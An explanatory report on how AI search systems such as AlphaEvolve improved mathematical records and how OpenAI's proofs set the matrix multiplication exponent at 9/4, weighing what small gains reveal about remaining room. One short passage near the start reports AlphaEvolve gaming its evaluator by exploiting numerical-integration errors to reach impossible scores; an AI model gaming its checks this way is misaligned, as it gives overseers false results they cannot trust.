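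AlphaEvolve also failed in several ways, and sometimes succeeded only with expert help. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6, so it scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical family of constructions. It then reached 2.6390, a gain of 0.7%.

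A hint could help even if it contained no method. In a problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve's first constructions were much worse than the known ones. When the researchers gave it the known size but no method for reaching it, it soon found better constructions and eventually matched that size.

In their first experiment, the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions, and it found irregular ones that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. This risk is greater for problems that need approximation than for matrix products or cap sets, where the evaluator can check a candidate exactly.

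Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that could be found with existing mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Which records fell again?

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, download the best ones so far and discuss their methods. It opened in March 2026 with problems from the AlphaEvolve work. By May, agents had improved on the earlier results for 11 of 15 problems.

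The table compares AlphaEvolve's gains with later ones for eight of these problems. AlphaEvolve's figures are its best from 2025.

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Gain | Best by June 2026 | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.17% | 604 | 1.9% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.0008% | 0.380868 | 0.015% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5098 | 1.5032 | 0.44% | 1.50286 | 0.02% |
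| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.9610 | 8.1% | 0.9626 | 0.17% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 1.4581 | 1.4557 | 0.16% | 1.4523 | 0.23% |
| 16 points, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 0.006% | 12.88923 | 0.0003% |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | 2.6340 | 2.6360 | 0.08% | 2.6360 | none |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 0.7% | 2.6390 | none |

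The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years before Mikhail Ganzhinov's study of symmetric arrangements raised it to 592. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593, and a later result added 11 more spheres.

On EinsteinArena, several agents improved an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. One agent replaced the score with a simpler function that was easier to minimize, which almost eliminated the overlaps. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement with no overlaps. Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend this to 600 spheres. The arrangements with 594 to 600 spheres all shared a core of 496 spheres, and a search for related structures using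 a wider class of coordinates led to an arrangement of 604.

The gains on Erdős's problem follow a similar pattern but are much smaller. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training its language model while it works on a problem. The system lowered the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, a gain 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Its program combined gradient descent with random changes. EinsteinArena's agents then reached 0.380871, and another system, SimpleTES, reached 0.380868.

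Fewer than 11 of these are advances on human work. One of the largest gains, 8%, was on a problem connected with the prime number theorem. Bianchi and colleagues included it because people already knew much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's. At the other extreme, the record for 21 circles in a rectangle rose by about 0.000005%.

### Room for more, or fine-tuning near a ceiling?

Records for the first autocorrelation inequality look like fine-tuning. The problem is to find how low the peak of the probability density can be for the sum of two independent random numbers from the same distribution. Successive records improved the bound by 0.0045, 0.0021, 0.0003 and 0.000002. After AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032, the researcher Damek Davis tried many other optimization methods and could not improve on it. TTT-Discover later did, but only by 0.02%. These quickly shrinking gains suggest that numerical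 optimization is close to its limit on this problem.

The best possible value may be lower than that. Mathematicians have proved only that it is at least 1.28, about 15% below the record. They once conjectured that it was π/2, about 1.571, but a numerical search with only ten steps can beat that.

For other records, a much larger gain followed small ones, so a run of small gains can be misleading. The kissing number record rose by one sphere and then by 11. In the second autocorrelation problem, gains of 0.8% and 0.6% were followed by one of 6.6%. After FunSearch, the rate for cap sets rose by at most 0.001 in each of two steps, then by 0.0075.

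The larger gains usually followed a change in the representation, the form in which the search or the mathematician wrote solutions. Solutions to the second autocorrelation problem went from 50 steps to 50,000, the kissing arrangements could use a wider class of coordinates, and Lu's building blocks could contain lines. FunSearch made most of its gain on cap sets after the researchers restricted the search to symmetric sets. Small gains may therefore mean that one representation is near its limit while the problem still has much room for improvement.

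*Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (2024) proves such a limit for admissible sets by showing that, apart from a few simple families, only finitely many complete ones exist. Incomplete sets can still give better rates, as FunSearch's 24-block set did, but researchers can't keep raising the rate just by finding ever larger complete sets.

The number of times a record has been broken is also weak evidence of how much further it can improve. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proves that for every cap set there is another, in a higher dimension, with a better growth rate. Mathematicians could therefore keep breaking the growth-rate record forever, even if all the remaining gains added up to less than 0.001%.

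## Why did search barely move the matrix multiplication exponent when it could still fall to 9/4?

Search barely moved the exponent because it was tuning a method that could never have reached 9/4. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω, which measures how fast the minimum number of operations grows with matrix size, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that ω cannot be lower.

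The table gives the main bounds since 2023. Duan, Vassilevska Williams, Alman and their colleagues found the first three. Zadeh (2026) published the fifth in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* on October 6, the day OpenAI released its own results.

| Year | What was new | Upper bound on ω | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Refined laser method | 2.371866 | – |
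| 2024 | Further refinement | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | Further refinement | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026 | Larger optimization, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |
| 2026 | Optimization using symmetries | 2.371159 | 0.000018 |
| 2026 | OpenAI: new way to join products | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| 2026 | OpenAI: polynomial multiplication | 2.25 | 0.008 |

The drop from 2.371177 to 9/4 is 0.1212, about 750 times the gain from search in August. All the refinements from 1990 to August 2026 lowered the bound by only 0.0043. If every method had the same overhead, matrices would need about 10^1,858 rows for the August gain to halve the number of operations, but only about 300 rows for the drop to 9/4 to do so.

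### How the laser method turns ω into a numerical problem

Strassen's first bound came from applying one small scheme recursively. In 1981, Arnold Schönhage showed that a scheme for several separate matrix products also gives a bound. If R multiplications are enough for separate products of formats k₁×m₁×n₁, k₂×m₂×n₂ and so on, then

(k₁m₁n₁)^(ω/3) + (k₂m₂n₂)^(ω/3) + … ≤ R

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, recounts a surprising example that Schönhage found. In one case, the task is to multiply a column of four numbers by a row of four, which takes 16 multiplications, and to compute a separate dot product of length nine, which takes nine. Schönhage's scheme does both with 17 multiplications. The scheme is approximate, but its error can be made as small as one likes, which is enough to bound ω. The inequality becomes 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17,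 which holds only if ω is below 2.55.

Many computations that use few multiplications contain matrix products that share inputs or outputs, so Schönhage's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. Strassen introduced the laser method in the 1980s to separate these products. It runs many copies of such a computation together and sets some entries to zero until the remaining products share no inputs or outputs. If the copies use R multiplications in total and leave N separate products of m×m matrices, then N·m^ω ≤ R, so keeping more products, or larger ones, gives a better bound on ω.

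From 1990 until OpenAI's results, every record started from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, a family of computations that need few multiplications. Researchers improved the choice of what to keep, and they describe that choice with a long list of proportions. Dupont and colleagues arranged the copies in groups of eight, then split each group into two groups of four and each of those into pairs. There are many ways to make each split, and the proportions set how often to use each way.

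The 2025 record used groups of four. Larger groups help because some products that are separate in a smaller group merge into bigger ones, but the number of proportions rises steeply, from about 25,000 for groups of four to 7 million for groups of eight.

A program then searches for the proportions that give the lowest bound. It doesn't have to find the best list, because Alman and colleagues had shown that any list of proportions satisfying the constraints proves a bound on ω. One quantity in the formula has no exact expression, but replacing it with an overestimate can only weaken the bound, so the result is still rigorous.

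### AlphaEvolve's share of the gain

An optimizer can get stuck on this problem at a point that no small change improves, even though better points exist. Dupont and colleagues first rewrote the problem so that gradient descent could run in parallel on machine-learning hardware, which lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimization program, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162. AlphaEvolve's share was about 0.000065, or 40%.

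The other 60% came from the larger groups and the new optimizer together, and the published figures do not separate their effects. AlphaEvolve's share also depends on the optimizer it started with, since a better one would have left less room for improvement.

Zadeh's result shows that the August program had not found the best proportions. Zadeh used symmetries to reduce the problem to 212,820 numbers, about 3% of the original total, and optimized them with a quasi-Newton method, a standard technique that estimates both the slope and how it changes. This lowered the bound by another 0.000018, about a ninth of the August gain. In the last stage, the program evaluated the formula and its slope 10,087 times but lowered the bound by less than 0.000002.

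### A limit that no tuning could pass

Researchers had known for years that this approach had little room left to improve. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the decades-old method as having reached its limit with that year's record. Refinements then lowered the bound a little further, but Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had already proved in 2015 that a broad generalization of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, cannot give a bound below 2.3078. Almost half of the distance from 2.371177 to 9/4 was therefore out of reach even for a perfect optimizer.

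An early example of Strassen's shows what the laser method loses. The inputs are x₀, x₁, …, x_q and y₀, y₁, …, y_q, and the task is to compute q outputs, zᵢ = x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. Done directly, this takes 2q multiplications. An approximate method needs only q + 1, because

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ

The method computes x₀y₀ once, subtracts it from each of the q products on the left and divides by λ. This leaves zᵢ plus an error of λxᵢyᵢ, which goes to zero as λ does.

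The outputs look like the product of a 1×2 matrix, with entries x₀ and y₀, and a 2×q matrix. If they were, the implied exponent would be 3·log(q + 1)/log(2q), or about 2.321 for q = 3. But y₀ is on the right in its products, and moving it to the left can change the result when the entries are matrix blocks, because the order of multiplication then matters. The laser method avoids this problem by discarding overlapping parts, but Strassen's bound from this computation was a weaker 2.479.

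OpenAI's proofs contain a way to join the overlapping parts into one large matrix product, which Li calls the untwisting lemma. Suppose that q products of the same format all add into the same outputs. The lemma combines them with polynomial multiplication in four steps:

1. Make a copy of every left input and every right input for each power of a variable t. When two inputs meet, their powers add, as in t²·t³ = t⁵.
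2. For each of the q products, keep only the terms with one chosen total power, and choose a different total for each product. The products then no longer share outputs.
3. Many pairs of powers add up to the same total, so each output is now a sum over at least q pairs. This makes the inner dimension of each product at least q times as large.
4. Polynomial multiplication of the necessary length takes 2q multiplications, so 2q copies of the original computation yield q separate enlarged products. The net cost is two copies for each enlarged product.

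The factor of two doesn't affect the exponent, because one can apply the lemma just once to a very large number of copies. Applying the lemma to Strassen's 1980s example with q = 3 gives ω < 2.322, which is lower than a bound that required optimizing 7 million numbers.

No choice of those 7 million numbers could have produced this step, because they all describe which parts of the copies to keep, whereas the lemma adds polynomial multiplication from outside. AlphaEvolve could improve the optimizer, but the optimizer could still only output a list of proportions, so improving it could only bring that list closer to the best one.

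OpenAI reports that an unreleased internal model produced all three of its preprints, which makes them useful to compare. According to Li, the first refined the laser method and improved the bound only slightly. The second introduced the new way of joining products and reached 2.258, although it started from a member of the same Coppersmith–Winograd family. The third started from ordinary polynomial multiplication and reached 9/4. Almost all of the drop came with the new way of joining products, and the change of starting point lowered the bound by the last 0.008.

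The model could change the method because its task was to prove a theorem, not to fill in a fixed list of numbers. It may not have needed much computing either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average for a released result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but gives no separate figure for matrix multiplication. That average leaves out failures. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372.

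### From cheap polynomials to 9/4

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) builds the proof from two facts and a few conversion rules. The first fact is that a polynomial with a coefficients can be multiplied by one with b coefficients using a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of the ab that the direct method takes. One evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and works out the coefficients of the product from the results. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

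Second, polynomial products contain simple matrix products. If *g* has one coefficient, *f*·*g* multiplies each of the *a* coefficients of *f* by a single number, which is a matrix product of format *a*×1×1. Three simple products, one for each dimension, combine into a matrix product of any format.

The tripling rule gets three products out of one. Its smallest case has two coefficients in f and four in g, so the product takes five multiplications. If one first multiplies the middle coefficients g₁ and g₂ by a small number ε, the five coefficients of the result are:

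- f₀g₀
- f₁g₀ + εf₀g₁
- ε(f₀g₂ + f₁g₁)
- f₀g₃ + εf₁g₂
- f₁g₃

As ε shrinks, the first two become f times g₀, and the last two become f times g₃. Dividing the middle one by ε gives f₀g₂ + f₁g₁, a dot product of length two. Computing these three results directly would take six multiplications, but this method takes five. In general, one product of f with a polynomial of 3b + a − 1 coefficients yields three products of f with polynomials of b coefficients, though one of these products is rearranged, like the dot product here.

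The trading rule turns two products of equal length into a longer one and a shorter one. If h has b + 1 coefficients and k has b − 1, the rule finds f·h and f·k using two products of f with polynomials of b coefficients. With h written as h₀ + t·h′, where h₀ is its first coefficient, the two products are f·(εh₀ − t·k) and f·(εh′ + k). The second product approaches f·k as ε approaches 0. Adding t times the second product to the first cancels the terms in k and leaves ε·f·h, and dividing by ε gives f·h.

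All the products from these rules share the factor f. The untwisting lemma, which Amanov and colleagues use in a slightly different form, joins these products into larger matrix products.

A simplified version of Li's calculation shows where 9/4 comes from. Let the value of a polynomial product be the number of multiplications the textbook method would use for the matrix product one can make from it. By the untwisting lemma, the values of products that share f add up.

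1. Fix f with L coefficients and vary b, the number of coefficients in g. By the trading rule, the values at b − 1 and b + 1 add up to at most twice the value at b. Each extra coefficient therefore adds no more value than the one before it.
2. By the tripling rule, lengthening g from b to 3b + L − 1 coefficients at least triples the value. The 2b + L − 1 extra coefficients together add at least twice the value at b.
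3. The first extra coefficient adds at least as much as the average one, which is 2/(2b + L − 1) of the value at b. When b = L, this is about 2/(3L), so making g 1% longer raises the value by at least about two-thirds of 1%.
4. The same holds for f. Making both polynomials 1% longer raises the value by at least about 4/3 of 1%, so the value grows at least as fast as L^(4/3).
5. An n×n matrix product has a value of n³ and needs about n^ω multiplications, so a product with value V needs about V^(ω/3). With V = L^(4/3), that is L^(4ω/9). Multiplying the polynomials takes only 2L − 1 multiplications, so 4ω/9 cannot exceed 1, and ω is at most 9/4.

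Most of the techniques were old. Interpolation is classical, and Li describes the proof of the untwisting lemma as an asymmetric use of Strassen's laser method with polynomial multiplication added. In hindsight, the step that researchers had missed during decades of refinement was fairly short.

OpenAI proved the bound for complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field, including arithmetic modulo 2. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues did the same with a different tool in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026). The method gives stronger results for some rectangular matrices. Multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix takes n⁵ multiplications with the textbook method, but now needs only slightly more than n⁴ operations. The result has n⁴ entries, so almost no further improvement is possible in this case.

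### An explicit algorithm

OpenAI's proof shows that fast methods exist without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs them. For any target exponent above 9/4, it gives a fixed scheme for multiplying matrices of some size and applies that scheme to blocks, as Strassen did with his seven products. The resulting algorithm multiplies matrices of whole numbers using only whole-number arithmetic. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm.

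Pass generalizes the tripling rule so that c polynomial multiplications do the work of c + 2, with slightly longer inputs. Repeating this in many variables gives any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10, this is about 2.367, already below the August bound. For c = 100, it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass still calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

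### Why ω cannot be lower

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of their rules can give a bound below 9/4. This limit applies only to their method, just as the limit of 2.3078 applies only to the laser method. Another method might have done better, and Li knew of no obstacle to reaching 2 with polynomial multiplication.

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument, which is by contradiction, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. It concerns networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, built from small parts that each handle at most three bits. A method that beat 9/4 could be used repeatedly to compress these networks. Enough rounds would make them smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so the method cannot exist. The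 number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which each tensor has a value that behaves like a distance. In matrix multiplication, the three shared indices form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms.

Until then, the best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and a constant factor does not change the exponent. Many researchers expected ω to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by the proof of a lower bound above 2 than by the value itself, because he had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside rebuild of OpenAI's Lean proof passed two separate proof checkers.

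### What the result leaves unchanged

The proof concerns growth rates and does not make any program faster, because the known methods with exponents near 9/4 have overheads far too large for any real matrix. The laser-method records also relied on methods with such overheads, so the August gain had no practical effect either. The proof does help theorists, who state the running times of many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra in terms of ω, because those bounds now have a definite value.

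The best known schemes for small formats also stay the same, at 48 multiplications for a 4×4 product in ordinary arithmetic and 23 for a 3×3 product. A separate result from October 2026, which Perminov cites, raised the lower bound for 3×3 to 21. A value of 9/4 for ω does not determine the rank of any small format.

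## What can the size of a gain tell us about the room that is left?

The size of a gain is a poor guide to how much room for improvement is left. AI search made small gains both in sorting three elements, where it reached a proven limit, and on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is still far above its proven lower limit. A run of small gains is evidence that the current search method will not find a large one, but it doesn't show whether the problem or the method is the reason.

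### Gains as a share of the remaining gap

The share of the gap that a gain closes is a more useful measure than the percentage gain. The gap is the distance between the old record and the proven limit. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve cut the number of multiplications from 49 to 48. *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026) quotes Bläser's result that multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×n matrix takes at least 2mn + 2n − m − 2 multiplications when m ≥ n ≥ 3. For m = n = 4 that limit is 34, so the gap was 15 multiplications and AlphaEvolve closed one of them, or 6.7%.

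The table repeats this calculation for other problems. The limit for 2×4×5 matrices comes from *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026), and Davis gives the upper bound of 868 for the kissing number.

| Problem | Before | After | Proven limit | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three elements, instructions | 18 | 17 | 17 | 5.6% | 100% |
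| Skew-symmetric matrix times vector, n = 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 500,499 | 499,500 | 50% | 99.8% |
| Bin packing, 100,000 items (limit set to 100) | 103.79 | 100.03 | 100 | 3.6% | 99% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.9610 | 1 | 8.1% | 65% |
| 2×4×5 product | 33 | 32 | 31 | 3.0% | 50% |
| 4×4 product | 49 | 48 | 34 | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5098 | 1.5032 | 1.28 | 0.44% | 2.9% |
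| Cap set growth rate (FunSearch) | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | 2.755 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.17% | 0.36% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.0008% | 0.16% |
| Exponent ω, August 2026 | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | 2.25 | 0.007% | 0.13% |
| 3×3 product | 23 | 23 | 21 | none | none |

The percentage improvement in a record often differs widely from the percentage of the gap it closes. By June 2026, later systems had lowered the record on Erdős's problem by 0.015% in total, which closed 3.1% of the gap. AlphaEvolve's gain on the first autocorrelation inequality was nearly 30 times as large in percentage terms but closed a slightly smaller share of its gap.

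Most of these shares are minimums, because the best possible solution may fall short of the proven limit. The true gap would then be smaller, and the gain would have closed more of it. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve closed half of the gap if the true minimum is 47, and all of it if the minimum is 48. The limit for the exponent is exact, so the 0.13% is exact too.

The 100% figure for sorting holds only for programs limited to the kinds of instruction AlphaDev could use. Mankowitz and colleagues let a program read each memory location only once and did not let it compare a value directly with one in memory. Neri's 14-instruction program breaks both rules, and its loop makes it execute 20 instructions whenever the third value is smaller than the larger of the first two. If such programs count, the gap below 18 instructions was at least four instructions, and AlphaDev closed at most a quarter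 of it.

### Why a weak lower bound overstates the room

When a lower bound is far below the true minimum, the gap between the bound and the best known algorithm overstates the room left for improvement. For over 20 years, the best lower bound for multiplying 3×3 matrices was 19 multiplications, which seemed to leave room to save up to four of the 23 in use. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, recounts how other researchers raised the bound modulo 2 to 20, 21 and then 22 during 2026, and proves that the minimum is 23. No saving is therefore possible modulo 2 or with whole-number coefficients, so no 3×3 scheme of either kind can beat Strassen's exponent.

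In ordinary arithmetic with fractions, it may still be possible to save up to two of the four multiplications in the earlier gap. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3x3 Matrices*, credits the lower bound of 21 to Andrey Ivanov, who released it in October 2026. Over the year, proofs halved the gap by raising the lower bound, while searches found no method that uses fewer multiplications.

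Lower bounds are hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every scheme, including those nobody has thought of. A common approach, the substitution method, starts from special cases. Suppose A is a multiple of the identity matrix, A = tI for some number t. Then AB = tB, which takes nine separate multiplications, one for each entry of B. In any 3×3 scheme, at least nine products must therefore use a sum of A entries that does not vanish for matrices of this kind. If a scheme had 22 products, at most 13 could use sums that do vanish.

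Every special case gives a limit like this. Tomar combined the limits from 496 classes of special cases with some further constraints. There are only 511 possible sums of A entries modulo 2, so a computer can list every set of 22 sums that satisfies all the conditions. The list contains about 75 million sets, counting those related by a symmetry as one. For each set, an exhaustive search looked for B entries and destinations that would complete a correct scheme, and found none. The proof checker Lean confirmed the result.

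This approach does not carry over directly to fractions, because there are infinitely many possible sums. For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, there are 65,535 sums instead of 511, so an exhaustive search is far harder. The wide gap for 4×4 matrices may therefore reflect the difficulty of proving lower bounds more than any room for better schemes.

A better lower bound can change how much of the remaining gap an earlier gain is seen to have closed. For the 2×4×5 format, an older formula of Bläser's gives a lower bound of 28 multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's step from 33 to 32 closed a fifth of the gap. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* raised the bound to 31 in September 2026, which makes the same step half of the gap. The paper proves that multiplying an n×2 matrix by a 2×m matrix takes at least (n + 2)m + n − 3 multiplications when m ≥ n ≥ 4. The formula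 also covers 2×4×5 because reordering the three dimensions does not change the number of multiplications required.

For 3×2 matrices times 2×m matrices, the paper's lower bounds are 15, 20, 25 and 30 for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Hopcroft and Kerr's schemes reached these numbers in 1971, so no further improvement was possible. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both searched the first three of these formats and did not improve them.

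OpenAI's proof that ω = 9/4 also gives a lower bound for every size of matrix, which Maier states as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4×4 matrices, 4^(9/4) is about 22.6, so the bound is only 12. That is weaker than Bläser's 34 and even the 16 that follows from letting A be a multiple of the identity. At small sizes, the constant factors that a growth rate ignores determine the count. The new bound exceeds Bläser's 2.5n² − 3n only for matrices with at least 621 rows.

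For the exponent, the proof raised the lower limit from 2 to 9/4. Measured against the old limit, the August gain closed 0.04% of the gap, about a third of its actual share. Although the old limit was far too low, it would still have been enough to show that most of the room for improvement remained.

### Does a stalled search mean that little is left?

One can argue that little room is left because people and computers have searched hard for decades, the latest gains are tiny, and searches keep matching the record without beating it. If much better solutions existed, one of these searches should have found one. Davis holds a cautious version of this view, pointing out that no better solution may exist for some of the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to beat the record. The proofs for 3×2 matrices show that this is true of some matrix products.

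Finding many equally good solutions seems like strong evidence that little room for improvement is left, because it suggests that the search was broad. The table compares four cases in which it has since become clear whether there was room to improve.

| Record | Distinct solutions found | Was a better one possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 product, 7 multiplications | 1 | No |
| Sorting three elements, 17 instructions | 5,602 | Not with the same kinds of instruction |
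| 3×3 product with whole-number coefficients, 23 multiplications | at least 43,715 | No |
| 4×4 product in ordinary arithmetic, 49 multiplications | more than 14,000 | Yes, 48 |

The number of different schemes that tie a record does not show whether the record can be beaten. Perminov notes that every 2×2 scheme with seven multiplications is a version of Strassen's, and seven is the minimum. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications, yet a better scheme exists. AlphaTensor's schemes all used whole-number coefficients, which the better scheme cannot do, and 49 may still be the minimum for whole numbers. If so, AlphaTensor's failure to beat 49 was good evidence of the limits of whole-number schemes, but poor evidence that 49 was the minimum for the problem as a whole.

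The best reply to the argument for exhaustion is that thousands of failures in one representation are not evidence about another. Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks when good solutions are rare. FunSearch reached its record cap set of 512 points in only four of 140 runs. At that rate, someone who stopped after 30 runs would have had a 42% chance of missing it.

The argument holds for the laser method, which was close to exhausted, but not for the matrix multiplication exponent itself, which still had room to fall. Most of the stall near 2.37 must have come from the method, because the records stalled 0.12 above the true value of 9/4 and the bound fell to 9/4 soon after the method changed. Maier suggests that the true value would explain why decades of methods stalled where they did, but this seems doubtful given that gap.

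### Does a gain mean that more is possible?

The argument that further gains are possible starts from the fact that any gain, however small, proves the old record was not optimal. If experts missed an existing improvement for decades, their failure to find another is only weak evidence that none exists. A search can also miss better solutions that its representation excludes. Epoch AI doubts that 48 multiplications is the minimum for 4×4 matrices, while Perminov is more neutral about 3×3 matrices.

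A gain shows only that the old record was not optimal. The new record may be optimal, as it was for sorting three elements with AlphaDev's instructions. The halving for skew-symmetric matrices left almost nothing more to save, so a large gain can be the last large one. Many more gains can also follow a small one.

The point about representation is harder to answer, because people can always argue that better solutions lie where nobody has looked. On its own, this is a reason for doubt, not evidence that they exist. Sometimes a proof removes the doubt. For example, the lower bounds for 3×2 matrices hold over every field, so no scheme that uses fractions or complex numbers can beat the ones from 1971.

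A method's own limit also doesn't show how far the problem can be improved; only a lower bound on the problem itself could show that. The laser method's limit of 2.3078 turned out to be well above the true exponent, while the limit of 9/4 that Amanov and colleagues proved for the new method was equal to it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a small gain as evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real problem. Suppose that there are three possibilities, all equally likely before the search:

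- The record is near the limit.
- There is large room, and it is within reach of this kind of search.
- There is large room, but it is out of reach of this kind of search.

We expect a small gain in the first and third cases, so we assign it a probability of 0.9 in each. If a lot of room for improvement is within reach, the search would probably find a large gain, so we assign a small gain a probability of 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability, then dividing by the sum of the products (about 0.667), gives the posterior probabilities.

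| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a small gain | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| Large room within reach | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| Large room out of reach | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |

The small gain lowers the probability of large room within reach from 33% to 10%. It doesn't help us choose between the other two possibilities, which remain equally likely. The total probability of large room falls from 67% to 55%, but only because large room within reach has become less likely.

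Sorting three elements with AlphaDev's instructions is an example of the first possibility. The second autocorrelation problem is an example of the second, because AlphaEvolve made its large gain there only when the researchers ran it for longer. The exponent in August 2026 is an example of the third.

The autocorrelation problem shows that the assumed chance of a small gain in the second case matters most. A short run may find only a small gain even when a longer run would find a large one. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the posteriors become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A small gain from a quick experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about the room left than a small gain from a long and varied search.

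Separating the first possibility from the third requires evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a second search uses a wider representation and also finds only a small gain. Let the chance of that result be 0.9 under the first possibility, 0.2 under the second and 0.5 under the third, where the wider representation might have brought the large room within reach. The result would then change the posteriors in the table to 0.62, 0.03 and 0.35. A strong lower bound would separate the two possibilities more clearly, and a large gain would rule out the first. Another small gain from the same search would add little, because it would depend on the same representation.

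### Which problems do researchers choose, and which results do they publish?

AI search needs an evaluator, so researchers choose problems where a computer can score a candidate quickly. The known gains are therefore not a random sample of what search can do on mature problems. Davis quotes Simon Frieder telling *Nature* that AlphaEvolve will probably be useful only for a "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve through code.

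AI search needs an evaluator, and this can limit the size of its gains. A fast evaluator also helps people who use ordinary computer search, so they may already have found many of the easy gains on problems that have one. The need for an evaluator can also restrict the search to one representation. For example, the laser method made the matrix multiplication exponent searchable, but it also kept the search from finding a bound below 2.3078.

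Researchers may also favour problems where the visible gap is wide. Davis asks whether AlphaEvolve's developers tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap is especially large, or also tried other dimensions and left out the failures. The developers say on their results page that they omitted, "to avoid clutter", problems on which AlphaEvolve only matched the record. With those problems included, AlphaEvolve beat the record on only about a fifth of the total, so its median gain was zero.

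Matches are useful evidence for this reason. A long list of matched records, with the effort spent on each, would show how often a search gets no further than the known record, and later proofs would show how often that record was the best possible result. The study of 67 problems by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner came closer to such a list because they reported every problem they tried.

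Selection matters even more for systems that prove theorems. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

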